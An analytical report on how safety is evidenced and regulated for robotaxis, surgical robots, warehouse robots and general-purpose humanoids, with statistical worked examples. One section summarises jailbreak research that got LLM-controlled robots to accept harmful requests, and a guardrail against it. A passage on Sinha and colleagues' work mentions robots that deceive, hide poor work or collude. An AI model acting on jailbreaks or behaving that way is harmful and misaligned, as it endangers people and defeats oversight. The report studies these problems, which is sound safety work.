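Waymo's crash rate stayed far below its human benchmark during this period. When the company announced the recall, it said its vehicles had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

That figure can be correct and still give almost no information about safety around school buses. Suppose Waymo's cars had illegally passed 1,000 stopped buses, and one such pass in 10,000 injures a child. The expected number of injuries would be 0.1, compared with the 183 injury crashes of all kinds in Waymo's record. No analysis of the overall rate could detect so small a difference. But every car runs the same software, so the same arrangement of bus, lights and lanes can produce the same mistake on any school day. The risk also falls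 on a small group of children rather than on everyone on the road.

Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). It may be right. On January 12, one Waymo car and five vehicles driven by people passed a school bus, but nobody can compare the two groups' failure rates without knowing how many buses each encountered. Even if the cars already do better than people, a regulator has good reason to demand a repair, because one successful update corrects the whole fleet.

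The reporting order works much better when there is an impact. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. A report under the order prompted NHTSA to open an investigation five days later (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

### Blocked streets and emergency crews

Crash counts also omit people who are harmed because help arrives late. Before the Cruise crash, San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking roads and disrupting their work. In December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked streets during a power cut in the city, and the company temporarily suspended service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* (2026). The US Department of Transportation has urged developers to fix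 the problem, saying that a vehicle that can't safely interact with emergency crews is a danger to the public, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

California's 2026 rules require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, according to the California DMV. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule, and the company has 72 hours to respond. These notices create a record of violations that don't involve a crash, which the federal order does not provide.

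### Adverse events in robotic surgery

The FDA has collected reports of harm from medical devices for decades, in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but individual surgeons report only if they choose to.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into the patient in about 15% of the reports, and electricity arced from an instrument in about 10%. In roughly 7%, the surgeons had to switch to a non-robotic technique. Bench tests can measure how often a new instrument breaks, but they are less likely to show how it wears in hundreds of hospitals or what surgeons do when it fails.

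There were about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 operations, or one in 1,200, and that rate stayed fairly steady over the years. Heart, chest, head and neck operations had higher rates than gynaecology and urology. Those operations are riskier whatever the surgeon uses, so the higher rates don't show that the robot is more dangerous in them.

The figures also don't show how often the robot caused harm. A report can describe a death that had nothing to do with the device, and staff may not report a death if they don't suspect the device. News stories and lawsuits can prompt a burst of reports about old operations. *Underreporting of Robotic Surgery Complications* (Cooper et al., 2013) used news reports and court records to identify eight cases that had been reported to the FDA late, incorrectly or not at all. There is no comparable database for operations with ordinary instruments,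 so researchers can't use these reports to decide which method is safer. The reports are most useful for finding a particular fault, such as a type of instrument that keeps arcing.

### Injuries in warehouses with robots

Employers in the United States keep logs of work injuries, and many must send OSHA a summary that includes the hours their employees worked. Researchers can therefore calculate injury rates, which they can't do with data from the crash-reporting order.

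*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) used these records to compare Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. The robots bring shelves to the workers, which spares them long walks and some heavy lifting, but the workers then stand in one place and repeat the same movements, often faster.

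Total injuries can rise even as severe ones become rarer. If a conventional warehouse had four severe and three minor injuries per 100 workers a year, these percentages would imply 2.4 severe and 5.3 minor ones with robots, raising the total from 7 to 7.7. Makers' tests of force limits and protective stops would not reveal this, because the harm comes from how the employer organises work around the robot, which can cause a strained shoulder without touching anyone.

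The study compared workplaces without randomly assigning workers to them, so other differences between the workplaces may explain part of the result. The logs also come from employers, who have a reason to classify injuries as minor or leave them out. In 2022 OSHA cited Amazon for failing to record injuries properly at six warehouses.

### Who approves an update

NHTSA doesn't review updates to driving software before release, but California reviews some changes. According to Covington, a company needs a permit modification for seven kinds of change, including a different level of automation and different days of operation. Each modification brings further requirements for test miles, the safety case and documents. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, the maker must have an audited process for managing updates and must check whether each update affects the vehicle's type approval.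 If it does, the maker must go back to the approval authority.

The FDA lets medical device makers agree on future changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in December 2022, and the agency issued detailed guidance for AI two years later. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the maker will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks.

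For example, a company might sell software that outlines the prostate on ultrasound scans so that a surgeon can prepare for an operation. The company expects to retrain the model on scans from newer machines. The plan could require testing the retrained model on 500 scans not used to develop it, with an average error of no more than 2 millimetres and no loss of accuracy on unusually large prostates. If the model meets these conditions, the company can release it without a new application. Otherwise, it must keep the old version or ask the FDA to review the change.

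The law also limits the predicate creep described earlier. A later manufacturer can claim substantial equivalence only to the version of a device that the FDA reviewed, not to one that changed under a plan.

A plan works only if its tests catch unsafe models. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tests ten such models independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each. Setting a pass mark is also much easier for outlining an organ than for driving through a city, where the maker and the regulator would first have to agree on which situations to test.

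### What retraining does to earlier evidence

Retraining adjusts many of a model's internal numbers at once, so a change meant to improve its response to school buses can also affect how it treats parked vans. The old record still has some value if the maker can show how the two versions differ. In the same traffic, any crash the new version has is either one the old version would also have had, or an additional one. So

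new crash rate ≤ old crash rate + rate of crashes that only the new version has.

The first term comes from miles driven on the road, and the maker can estimate the second by running both versions through the same recorded drives in simulation. Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes was below about 0.06 per million miles, based on its record for spring 2026. Suppose a retrained version drove 30 million representative miles in simulation and had no serious crash that the old version avoided. The second term would be below 0.1 and the sum below 0.16, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The limit on the sum holds with at least 90% confidence because it combines two 95% bounds.

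The new version would need about 14 million real miles to reach the human rate by itself, so the old record saves a great deal of driving. But the result depends on the simulator. If the new version brakes earlier, the cars behind it have to react, and a recording can't show how they would have.

| Earlier evidence | Value after the main model is retrained |
|---|---|
| Failure rates of brakes and sensors | Unchanged, unless the new model uses them much harder |
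| Tests of a separate safety function | Unchanged, if the function doesn't rely on the model |
| Scenario tests | The maker has to repeat them |
| Miles driven | Useful if the maker can compare the versions; otherwise mainly evidence about its development process |
| A supervised record | Weaker, because the person may also behave differently with the new version |
| A clinical trial | Depends on whether the change affects what the device does to the patient |

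### Harm before the repair

Eight weeks passed between the filmed incident in Atlanta and the update that Waymo expected to solve the problem. The fleet was driving two million miles a week, so it drove about 16 million miles before the update. It now drives about twice as far each week, and Waymo reportedly plans to expand it fivefold, to 20,000 vehicles. The larger fleet would drive about 160 million miles during a delay of the same length. Faster reporting helps, which is one reason Tesla sends the Dutch authority monthly reports and UN Regulation No. 185 includes in-service duties.

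A company can also reduce the harm by releasing an update to a few cars first. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears on average once every 100,000 miles. If 5% of Waymo's current fleet ran it for a week, those cars would drive about 200,000 miles and have an 86% chance of showing the fault at least once. If the whole fleet ran it, the fault would appear about 40 times in the same week.

A fault that occurs once every 10 million miles has only a 2% chance of appearing in that trial, so the public would probably encounter it first. A company that checks only for collisions can miss even a frequent fault, because a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone will seem to have completed a normal trip.

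## General-purpose robots and how they are tested today

A general-purpose robot takes open-ended instructions, so its job can change with every request, whereas a robotaxi's job stays the same even when software updates change how it drives. Most general-purpose robots run on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. The best-known of these robots are humanoids, with two arms and usually two legs. Companies have put them to work in warehouses and factories and have started selling them for homes.

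### From an instruction to a movement

The Californian company Figure builds humanoid robots that run on a model called Helix. Figure's *Helix* describes it as a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and words and produces movements. The original version has two parts. According to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*, the first part interprets the camera images together with an instruction such as "Pick up the gasket" and passes a numerical summary of the task to the second, which combines it with the latest sensor readings. The second part sends commands 200 times a second to an upper body that can move in 35 independent ways, so it produces 7,000 numbers a second without rules written by engineers.

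According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a later version controls every joint from the legs to the fingers, using cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips, and sensors that measure each joint's position. Figure trained another layer, which keeps the robot balanced, entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments.

As with the neural networks in aircraft, a robot model's response to a cup depends on its training data rather than a written rule. Physical Intelligence, another American company, measured the effect of training data in 2025 with a household model called π0.5. In tests that differed from its training, the full model followed 94% of instructions. A version trained without the data that stationary robots had collected in many other homes followed 33%.

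There are also far too many situations for anyone to specify the right response to each. A robot that can perform 50 actions on 200 household objects in 20 places faces 200,000 combinations. The number grows further when you include who is in the room, what they are allergic to and what the robot did an hour ago.

### Hazards that depend on meaning

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes physical safety from semantic safety. Physical safety means avoiding dangerous states, such as an arm moving too fast near someone's head. Engineers can define these states mathematically and have spent decades developing methods to avoid them. Semantic safety depends on what objects are and how people use them.

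| Action | Why it is dangerous | When the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old | The child may choke | Within seconds |
| Mixing bleach and ammonia while cleaning a kitchen | The mixture gives off toxic gas | Within minutes |
| Serving peanuts to someone with an allergy | The person may have a severe reaction | Usually within minutes |
| Leaving a blanket on a space heater | The blanket may catch fire | Perhaps hours later |
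| Switching off a building's power outside planned maintenance | People may depend on lifts or medical equipment | At any time until the power returns |

Limits on speed, force and distance don't prevent such harm, as the warehouse examples showed. Adding a rule for each danger doesn't help much either. A ban on uncut blueberries wouldn't cover grapes, and the robot would still have to recognise that the child is too young to eat them whole.

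Sinha and colleagues treat the two kinds of safety as ends of a spectrum. Hazards near the semantic end depend more on context and usually take longer to cause harm. The delay makes them hard to test. If a trial ends when the robot has tidied the blanket away, the tester records a success even though the room may catch fire that evening.

The robot can't sense some of these hazards. Without a smell sensor, for example, it can't tell that milk has gone off before serving it. To avoid others, it has to remember what it did earlier. If it loosened a jar's lid, it needs to remember that so it doesn't later pick the jar up by the lid.

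A robot can also carry out a sensible plan badly, for instance by crushing the bag of crisps it was asked to fetch. It may describe one plan and do something else, or respond to a request to clean by sweeping the rubbish under a rug. Sinha and colleagues add longer-term risks, such as robots that gather resources for themselves or secretly cooperate. These risks are much less certain than the blueberry example, because the experiments they cite on deception and collusion involved language models rather than robots.

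*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls.

### Success rates in 30 homes

Developers mostly test general-purpose robots by giving them a task many times and counting successes. One of the largest published tests came in September 2026, when Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test Helix 2.5. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. They had trained on these chores elsewhere, but the company had collected no data in the test homes.

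According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese report on the test, a living room counted as tidy only if all 13 to 15 toys were in the basket. A partly finished task earned no credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety.

Figure's robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A version trained on the same chores, but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, succeeded 9% of the time. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) says robots are getting better at adapting to new surroundings but are still far from doing housework dependably.

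The 95% confidence interval for a success rate p measured over n independent trials is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The observed rate was 56.4% over 420 trials, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 52% and 61%. This range is a little too narrow, because each home had 14 trials on average and a cramped bedroom can make several of them fail. If trials in the same home had a correlation of 0.1, the 420 trials would provide only as much information as about 183 independent ones, and the range would widen to between 49% and 64%, which is still too far from 9% for chance to explain the difference.

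Most robot experiments are much smaller, and researchers often repeat a task only 10 to 50 times. The table shows what researchers can conclude from different numbers of trials. The middle column uses a version of the formula that also works for small samples.

| Trials | 95% interval if 80% succeed | Highest plausible rate of harm if no trial caused any |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 26% |
| 20 | 58% to 92% | 14% |
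| 50 | 67% to 89% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 3.0% |
| 420 | 76% to 84% | 0.7% |

Even the last row is weak evidence of safety. A household robot that did ten chores a day and caused harm in 0.7% of them would cause harm about once every two weeks.

Success rates also don't measure safety. Figure's scoring counts both a towel that missed the basket and a movement so alarming that someone intervened as failures. A robot could also put every toy in the basket but leave the basket at the top of the stairs, where someone could trip over it. Sinha and colleagues recommend grading failures by severity, which would separate the harmless ones from those that matter to a regulator.

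The company also chose the chores and placed the objects. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports a warning from Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI. Cass argues that a polished demonstration reveals nothing about how a robot handles the rare and ambiguous situations that arise in homes with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. Cass also estimates that humanoid makers are about ten years behind driverless-car companies in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit would gain from more spending on such data, but driverless-car companies do have more experience, and Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles at one task.

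### Benchmarks of safety judgement

Developers test for semantic hazards, such as a robot handing blueberries to a baby who could choke on them, by describing or showing the situation to the model and checking its judgement. They do this because staging the situation with a real robot and baby would be unsafe.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which compares models' judgements with people's in situations where a robot might do something undesirable. Its developers generated these situations from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes. They also gave the models written rules of behaviour, called constitutions, and let a model revise those rules when they led to bad answers. The best constitution produced agreement with people 84.3% of the time. That result comes from the models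 of early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Injury reports are a good source because they record how people get hurt, including in ways a designer might not think of. But they describe accidents among people, and robots may make mistakes that no person would, such as failing to recognise a sleeping cat as an animal.

The score also measures a model's knowledge rather than a robot's behaviour. A question about a blanket and a heater draws attention to the danger, but in a real room the robot has to notice the heater while doing the laundry. Even if the model's language component recognises the hazard, the component that moves the arms may not act on it. Feng and colleagues therefore call for interactive tests, in which the robot has to deal with the results of its actions.

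Such tests can run in simulation. Some developers now use world models, which learn from recordings to generate what a robot would see after each action, so engineers don't have to build every kitchen by hand. But Sinha and colleagues note that world models struggle to predict things they haven't seen. If the recordings contain no burning blankets, the model may not show a blanket catching fire when a robot leaves it on a heater.

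### Attempts to induce harmful actions

Developers of language models routinely have testers try to make a model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming. Sinha and colleagues describe it as "still nascent" in robotics. Testers may reword an instruction or change how a scene looks, then check whether the robot does something it should refuse to do.

In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2025), Robey and colleagues tested three robots that took instructions through a language model, and often got a robot to accept every harmful request in a test set. Ravichandran and colleagues later built a separate safeguard, described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026), that works out which safety rules apply in the robot's surroundings and checks each plan against them. During attacks, it reduced the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from 92% to below 2.5%.

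That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is 92%. The 3/n rule doesn't help much here either, because attackers look for weak points instead of choosing instructions at random. A robot can also receive harmful requests from people who mean no harm, such as a teenager testing what it will agree to do.

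### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

The Oregon company Agility makes a two-legged robot called Digit, whose work is narrower than the term "general-purpose" suggests. At a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO, Digit lifts plastic boxes from mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. It has moved more than 100,000 boxes, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

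Earlier models of Agility's Digit robot had to work behind physical barriers, Claims Journal reported in September 2026. Barriers take up space, and an Agility executive said customers can't surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls.

The legal basis is the employer's general duty to keep the workplace safe. To help meet that duty, Agility Robotics had its robot Digit evaluated at a customer's site by a private test laboratory that OSHA recognises. The company's *Beyond the Hype* explains that such audits look for mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards. In *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work*, Agility says it built Digit to comply with standards including ISO 13849 on safety functions, ISO 10218 on industrial robots and R15.08 on mobile robots.

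Agility overstates Digit's status by calling the robot "regulatory-approved", since the laboratory isn't a regulator and OSHA doesn't approve robots. The company acknowledges that these evaluations apply only to the site where they take place. Even if a laboratory finds no way for Digit to crush a worker's hand at a conveyor, it hasn't examined what the robot would do with a different instruction.

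Digit has worked for more than 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites. Even if it had injured nobody, the 3/n rule would exclude only injury rates above about one per 22,000 hours. Because barriers separate Digit from people, the record also provides little evidence of how safe it would be beside them.

Agility's new model, Digit 5, is meant to work without barriers. It uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down, so safety depends on software recognising a person. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, Agility and the chip company NVIDIA will have the safety software and AI components inspected in an NVIDIA laboratory before a third party certifies them. The third party's work will matter more because NVIDIA supplies the computer that runs the detection system. Agility plans to expand in Europe early in 2027, just as the new EU Machinery Regulation begins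 to apply. The regulation requires outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning.

### Humanoids in homes

The Norwegian-American company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for household chores. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and would reach American homes in late 2026. At first NEO can't work fully autonomously, so human operators steer it. In October the Russian magazine Computerra described a robot already on sale but run by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

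A household robot can go on sale in the United States without any agency's approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall afterwards, and makers must tell it about defects that could create a substantial hazard. In the EU, the maker usually signs its own declaration that the robot meets safety requirements, as for other machinery.

A remote operator can recognise a baby or a bottle of bleach, which makes NEO safer against semantic hazards than its software alone. But the operator sees the room through cameras and acts after a delay. If the connection adds 0.2 seconds, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels another 10 centimetres before a correction reaches it. The owner also has to let a stranger see inside the home. As with a supervised car, a good record under remote control would measure the combined performance of the person and the machine.

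Makers disagree about whether humanoid robots are ready for homes. Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst thinks household humanoids are more than ten years away, according to Stacker. This view suits Agility's business, which sells to industry, but the reasoning is sound because a warehouse, unlike a home, can train its staff and keep children out.

### Known incidents

There is little public information about incidents. In February 2025, a video from a festival in Tianjin, China, appeared to show a Unitree humanoid lurching towards spectators behind a barrier. In November 2025, CNBC reported that a former safety engineer at Figure had sued the company. The engineer alleged that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected the allegations and said it had dismissed the engineer for poor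 performance.

The small number of cases does not show that these robots are safe. American employers must report serious work injuries to OSHA, but no federal rule like NHTSA's crash-reporting order requires robot makers to report each incident. If a robot drops a pan beside a child without hitting anyone, there may be no public record. Nobody outside the companies knows how many hours the robots have been used, so outsiders cannot calculate an incident rate.

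### Standards for walking robots

A two-legged robot may fall when a protective stop cuts its power. If it falls stiffly, like a pole pivoting at its foot, its top lands at a speed of

v = √(3gL),

where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is its height. For a robot 1.7 metres tall, that is about 7 metres per second, more than ten times the 0.63 metres per second that the earlier example allowed for contact with a person's chest. A robot that sits down first, as Digit 5 can, avoids most of this danger if it has time.

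The engineers' association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume that a robot is fixed in place or stays stable without power. According to an ISO proposal, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, so the standard would be published around mid-2028. Koetsier expects humanoids to start leaving their enclosures by April 2028, so some will probably work beside people before the standard is published.

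ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft in mid-2026. It covers only robots in workplaces that the public can't freely enter. It excludes household robots, robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, and the hazards of carrying dangerous loads such as acids and bases. The finished standard will therefore not apply to NEO, a household robot. A second part will cover installing the robots at a particular site.

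The German standards institute DIN lists a planned European version, which could help makers show that they meet EU machinery rules. Until it is available, they have to make their case by combining standards for other machines. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) cites a guide that examined five ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published.

### Consumer robots and China's humanoids

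UL 3300 is a published North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots in homes and shops. Test laboratories can certify a robot to it, but no general federal rule requires certification. A certificate is useful evidence about familiar product hazards, such as batteries that catch fire or parts that trap fingers, but it doesn't show that a robot will make sensible choices in a kitchen.

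China is moving fastest on standards written specifically for humanoids. Its market regulator has approved six national standards, including one on how the robots perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The perception standard is recommended rather than mandatory, as its GB/T prefix indicates.

In August 2026 China's industry ministry proposed creating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). They would cover testing methods, capability grades, identification codes for individual robots, safety and ethics. The government also wants to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, so large numbers may be at work before most of these standards are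 finished.

### Approval of open-ended behaviour

Regulators don't appear to have approved open-ended behaviour in any robot, and American law doesn't require such approval for robots in workplaces or homes. The closest precedent may be the Dutch approval of Tesla's driving software, which is also a large learned model. But that software has one task, and a driver watches it throughout.

The EU Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving, autonomous machines to keep to a defined task, a rule that would be hard to apply to a robot that accepts any request. A maker could define the task as "household chores", but that would allow almost any request, including one to clean with bleach and ammonia. The maker could instead list the chores it has tested, such as folding towels and making beds. An assessor could check that list, but the product would no longer be a general-purpose robot.

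## Which kinds of evidence could carry over to general-purpose robots

The evidence regulators have accepted for cars, surgical robots, warehouse trucks and drones depends on assumptions about how people will use the machine. A robot that accepts any request can break those assumptions even when its hardware works properly. Regulators have published little about which evidence they would still accept for such a robot. The assumptions in this table follow from how the methods work, but the last two columns are inferences, not the position of any authority.

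| Evidence | What it assumes | What a general-purpose robot changes | What could carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries counted over miles or hours | A stable mix of tasks | Owners keep finding new uses | Rates of harms that can happen in any task, such as falls |
| Scenario tests | A domain that someone can describe | Every home differs, and so does what happened there earlier | Tests for particular known dangers |
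| Equivalence | A fair comparator | No accepted machine does the same range of work | Comparisons of hardware, or of a single task |
| Clinical trials | A fixed use | The use can change after the trial | Trials of one use, such as helping a patient stand up |
| Limits on force, speed and distance | Harm that passes through contact | Some harm comes from what the robot does with objects | Protection against being struck or crushed |
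| Safety cases | An argument that covers whatever the system may do | Nobody can list everything it may do | The method, for a restricted set of tasks |

### Injury-free hours for a home robot

Suppose a maker wants to show that its household robot seriously injures someone no more than once per million hours. By the 3/n rule, the maker needs 3 million hours of use without such an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 8 hours a day would take 375 days.

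One serious injury per million hours of operation isn't an especially strict standard. A robot that works 8 hours every day runs for 2,920 hours a year, so a serious injury would happen in about one in 340 homes with such a robot each year.

The result would also be an average over everything the robots did. Giving someone medicine might fill 0.1% of a robot's time, or about half a minute a day. In 3 million hours, the fleet would spend 3,000 hours on it, which would rule out only injury rates above one per 1,000 hours of giving medicine. To get the same assurance for this task as for the robot as a whole, the fleet would need 3 billion hours of ordinary use.

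| Share of the robot's time | Injury-free hours of use needed | Time for 1,000 robots | Time for 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 3 million | 375 days | 4 days |
| A task that fills 10% | 30 million | 10 years | 38 days |
| A task that fills 1% | 300 million | 103 years | 375 days |
| A task that fills 0.1% | 3 billion | 1,027 years | 10 years |

The uncertainty about medicine matters little for an average owner because the robot so rarely gives any. But an owner who cares for a sick relative might use the robot to give medicine 10% of the time. At one serious injury per 1,000 hours of giving medicine, that home could expect one about every three and a half years, even though the fleet's overall record would look excellent.

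Total hours of operation are therefore useful evidence about falls and collisions, which can happen during any chore, but weak evidence about dangers specific to one chore or to homes that use the robot in unusual ways. The maker would also have to avoid major changes to the model while accumulating those hours, since retraining can make the earlier hours weaker evidence.

### Testing for facts the robot might miss

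A panel at the 2026 SAE World Congress, an engineering conference, recommended combining several layers of evidence and defining operating limits early, because nobody can list every scenario for machines in changing environments (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026, *Embodied AI in Action*). Perlo and colleagues (2025) write in *Embodied AI* that limits are easier to define for a car than for a robot that can enter homes, shops and schools, and conclude that no framework yet exists for certifying robots in such wide domains.

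Testers can still look for particular dangers. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. Moving the lamp can pull the pitcher off the table even if the arm stays well clear of it. The paper proposes testing such situations in pairs. The tester keeps the request and the positions of the objects the same, changes only whether the cord is caught, and checks whether the robot behaves differently.

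The same method can test whether a robot takes account of earlier events. In another proposed test, the robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, and later someone asks it to wipe a pale fabric chair. The folded cloth looks the same in all three versions of the test. In the first, the robot has cleaned the cloth and checked the result. In the second, the cleaning was interrupted. In the third, the only sign of cleaning is an entry in the robot's task record. Testers measure how much paint gets onto the chair. A robot that relies on the record alone could stain the chair, and the same mistake with bleach or raw chicken could hurt someone.

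Paired tests don't require a full description of the home, so they seem better suited to general-purpose robots than a fixed list of scenarios. But somebody has to think of each fact to change. If 20 yes-or-no facts matter in a room, 20 pairs can test each one separately, while testing every combination would take more than a million runs. As with cars, the pass rate doesn't measure how often people would be injured, because the tests don't show how often cords catch on pitchers in real homes.

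ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a robot's accuracy often drops from 95% in a controlled laboratory to 60% in the field. The paper doesn't identify the robots or tasks behind these figures, so they are a poor basis for predicting how a particular robot will perform. But they illustrate why a maker would have to repeat some of its laboratory tests in ordinary homes.

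### Comparators and trials

Substantial equivalence and the EU exemption that Tesla used both require an accepted product or rule for comparison, and it isn't obvious what that would be for a household robot. To compare the robot with people instead, a maker would need separate injury rates for the work of cleaners, parents and nurses, which would be much harder to obtain than police crash records.

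A written standard could serve as the comparator instead. The closest candidate is ISO 13482, which covers service robots outside industry and medicine. The final draft of its revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers physical contact between people and robots and the reliability of safety functions. But the revision sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026), IEEE Spectrum's interview with the South Korean technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee. If so, a maker could follow the standard's procedures, but an assessor would have no measured level of safety to compare the robot with.

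A randomised trial could give robots to some homes and not to others, which would avoid the need for a separate comparator. Researchers would count every serious injury in both groups, whether or not anyone blamed the robot. This could detect delayed harm and hazards that depend on meaning, even if nobody had listed them beforehand.

The trial would have to be very large. Suppose 2% of homes without a robot have a serious injury in a year. A robot that caused one serious injury per million hours would raise this to about 2.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 39,000 homes in each group. With about 1,100 in each, they could detect only a doubling of the injury rate. Even a large trial would provide evidence only about the ways participants used the robot. If a later update taught it to bathe children, the trial would not show whether it could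 do so safely.

### Approving one task or place at a time

The simplest proposal is to restrict the robot's use enough that the old assumptions hold again. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore recommend certifying robots for specific conditions, such as hospital wards or outdoor loading docks, instead of accepting "general-purpose claims". Prather's presentation for ASTM, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, also starts with how and where people use the robot.

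At least one maker, Figure AI, has supported tying certification to the application, according to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*. A person-detection device that meets an office standard, for example, may not be adequate in a harsh factory or outdoors. Perlo and colleagues suggest that the law could confine each robot to the domains its maker has declared, with stricter tests for riskier uses. The EU's rule about a "defined task and movement space" is already a step toward such limits for some machines.

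In its strongest form, this approach would let an authority approve a short list of tasks and add to it as evidence arrived, while a separate program blocked all other tasks. Each task would have a describable domain and perhaps a human benchmark. Rare tasks would become easier to test because the maker could have robots repeat them all day. A thousand robots running around the clock could spend 3 million hours giving medicine in 125 days instead of a thousand years. However, practice in test homes with volunteers would only approximate real use.

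The main objection to approving a robot only for listed tasks is that one household task can affect whether the next is safe. A cloth used to wipe up paint, for example, can smear paint on a chair if the robot wipes the chair next. With 50 approved tasks, there are 2,450 ordered pairs of different tasks to consider, plus longer sequences. Someone also has to decide whether the list covers a request. "Tidy the desk" may involve moving the lamp, and if the robot's own model decides whether that is allowed, the restriction is only as reliable as the model.

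These problems are much smaller in a warehouse, where a robot may have three tasks and the employer controls the surroundings. Task-by-task approval makes the best use of existing evidence there. It could work in homes for a limited product, but each task added to the approved list would require new evidence about the tasks already on it.

### Physical limits whatever the model does

Another proposal leaves the robot free to attempt any task and relies on a separate system to guarantee safety. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to behave safely can't be enough. The model may meet a situation unlike its training data, and recordings of real robots rarely include catastrophic failures it could learn from. Without a separate safeguard, the robot would carry out any dangerous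 action the model chose.

One proposal adds two checks outside the model. A "decision gate" examines the robot's plan and can send it back for revision. An "action gate" checks the movement commands and can change them, for example to keep the arm away from someone's face. Engineers could verify and update each check separately. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore also recommend independent "guardian" systems outside the neural network, which is the principle behind runtime assurance.

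The evidence for an action gate in warehouse robots could carry over almost unchanged to general-purpose robots. If a force limiter fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, that rate stays the same whether the robot is folding towels or moving a lamp, as long as the work doesn't wear the limiter out faster. This is an inference from how safety functions work, and this evidence needs fewer new assumptions than any other in the table.

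The European Union's Machinery Regulation partly relies on the same idea. Autonomous mobile machines must either work inside a protected zone or detect nearby people, domestic animals and obstacles, and they must do both if the risk assessment requires it. Where relevant, they must also have a function that lets a supervisor remotely stop them, restart them or move them to a safe position. They must be unable to operate when that function is inactive. It isn't clear how the supervisor requirement would apply to a household robot whose owner is asleep.

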